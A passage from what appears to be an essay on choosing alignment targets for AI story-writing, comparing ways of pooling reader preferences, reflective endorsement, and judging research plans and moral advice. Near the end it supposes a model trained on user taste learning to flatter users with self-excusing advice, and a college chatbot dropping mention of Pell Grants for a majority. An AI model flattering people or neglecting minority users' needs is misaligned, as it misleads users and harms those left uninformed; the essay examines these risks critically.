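|---|---|---|---|
| Always the compromise | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Always the plain story | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| A random story in proportion to first choices | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| All three stories, to choose from | 100% | 0% | 0% |

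Choosing a story at random, in proportion to how many readers prefer each, serves readers slightly worse on average than always giving them the plain one. Showing all three, the equivalent of Overton pluralism, gives everyone their favorite if they are willing to look at three stories. The model could save them time by offering three opening paragraphs instead. But real stories differ in far more than three ways, so someone still has to decide which differences to include. The developer also has to choose which population of readers the set should represent. A set that represents American Reddit users may leave out styles common in Nigerian or Japanese fiction.

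### What readers would endorse on reflection

All of these targets take readers' choices more or less as they are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI system should instead follow the standards appropriate to its role, and that people's preferences are only evidence of those standards. The standards for a bedtime storyteller differ from those for a ghostwriter or a literary novelist. A judge's preference for a calm ending would then be good evidence of the standards for bedtime stories but poor evidence of those for horror.

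One way to identify the standards is to ask what readers would endorse after rereading a story, comparing it with others and discussing it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes basing principles of behavior on what people with different values would agree to through fair deliberation. Since full deliberation usually takes too many resources, it suggests approximations that need fewer.

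This target is appealing because reflection could correct hasty choices. One of the writers who judged the author imitations suspected she had made some.

Nobody can observe what a reader would think after ideal reflection, though, and a developer who claims to know could use that claim to overrule any preference they dislike. Readers who enjoy a silly adventure may not change their minds after studying it, and they shouldn't have to. Reflection may also leave people just as divided, including over whether machine authorship should affect how much they value a story.

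Developers could run a small test of whether time and discussion improve readers' judgments. They could ask readers to choose between two stories right after reading them, then again after a week and a discussion with someone who disagreed. The second choices would be better training data if they were more consistent, but worse if people had merely adopted the view of the most confident speaker.

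### Research plans and moral advice

Stories share some problems with other work that is hard to check. Good judges of stories and research plans are scarce and need time to read them, which is why Ye and Benton tried their training method on both. Weak judges can mistake surface signs for quality, such as unusual words in a story that has nothing to say, controls and baselines in a plan that doesn't test its hypothesis, or a balanced tone in moral advice that ignores the person it would hurt.

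Experts in research also seem to rely on standards that they can't fully state. When Spangher and colleagues tested how well written criteria predicted which academic papers were accepted, the criteria captured 61% of the above-chance predictive power of a model trained on the texts. For crowd-rated stories, the share was 57%. The researchers also found that emphasizing stated criteria more made a preference model lose more of the unstated standards. Training a model on a checklist for research plans therefore risks much the same loss as training one on a checklist for stories.

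Research plans differ from stories because someone can carry them out. If two reviewers disagree about whether an experiment will detect an effect, running it can show that one of them was wrong. A single result may be due to luck, and some results take years, but a judge's accuracy can be measured over many plans. Developers could test an automatic judge on old proposals with known outcomes, as long as the results weren't in its training data. No such test exists for stories, so a training method that works for fiction has only been shown to satisfy its judges.

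A developer can handle disagreement among readers well by giving each one a different story, but shouldn't give each scientist the plan they already favor if only one of the plans will work. A compromise can be even worse, since combining half of one experiment with half of another may leave both questions unanswered.

Moral advice lies somewhere in between. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that her partner is unfaithful. The friend may later say she would have wanted to know, which corrects a mistaken prediction about her feelings. But her answer doesn't settle whether the person had a duty to tell her if doing so meant breaking a promise to someone else.

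Learning each user's taste is attractive for fiction, where a reader who gets exactly the story they like harms nobody by enjoying it. For advice, the same approach could teach a model to flatter, because people may like advice that excuses them at a friend's expense.

Following the majority can harm people whose needs differ from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. Training the chatbot on its users' preferences will make it mention the grants less often. Most users will be slightly happier, but some low-income students may never learn about the aid that could let them afford college.
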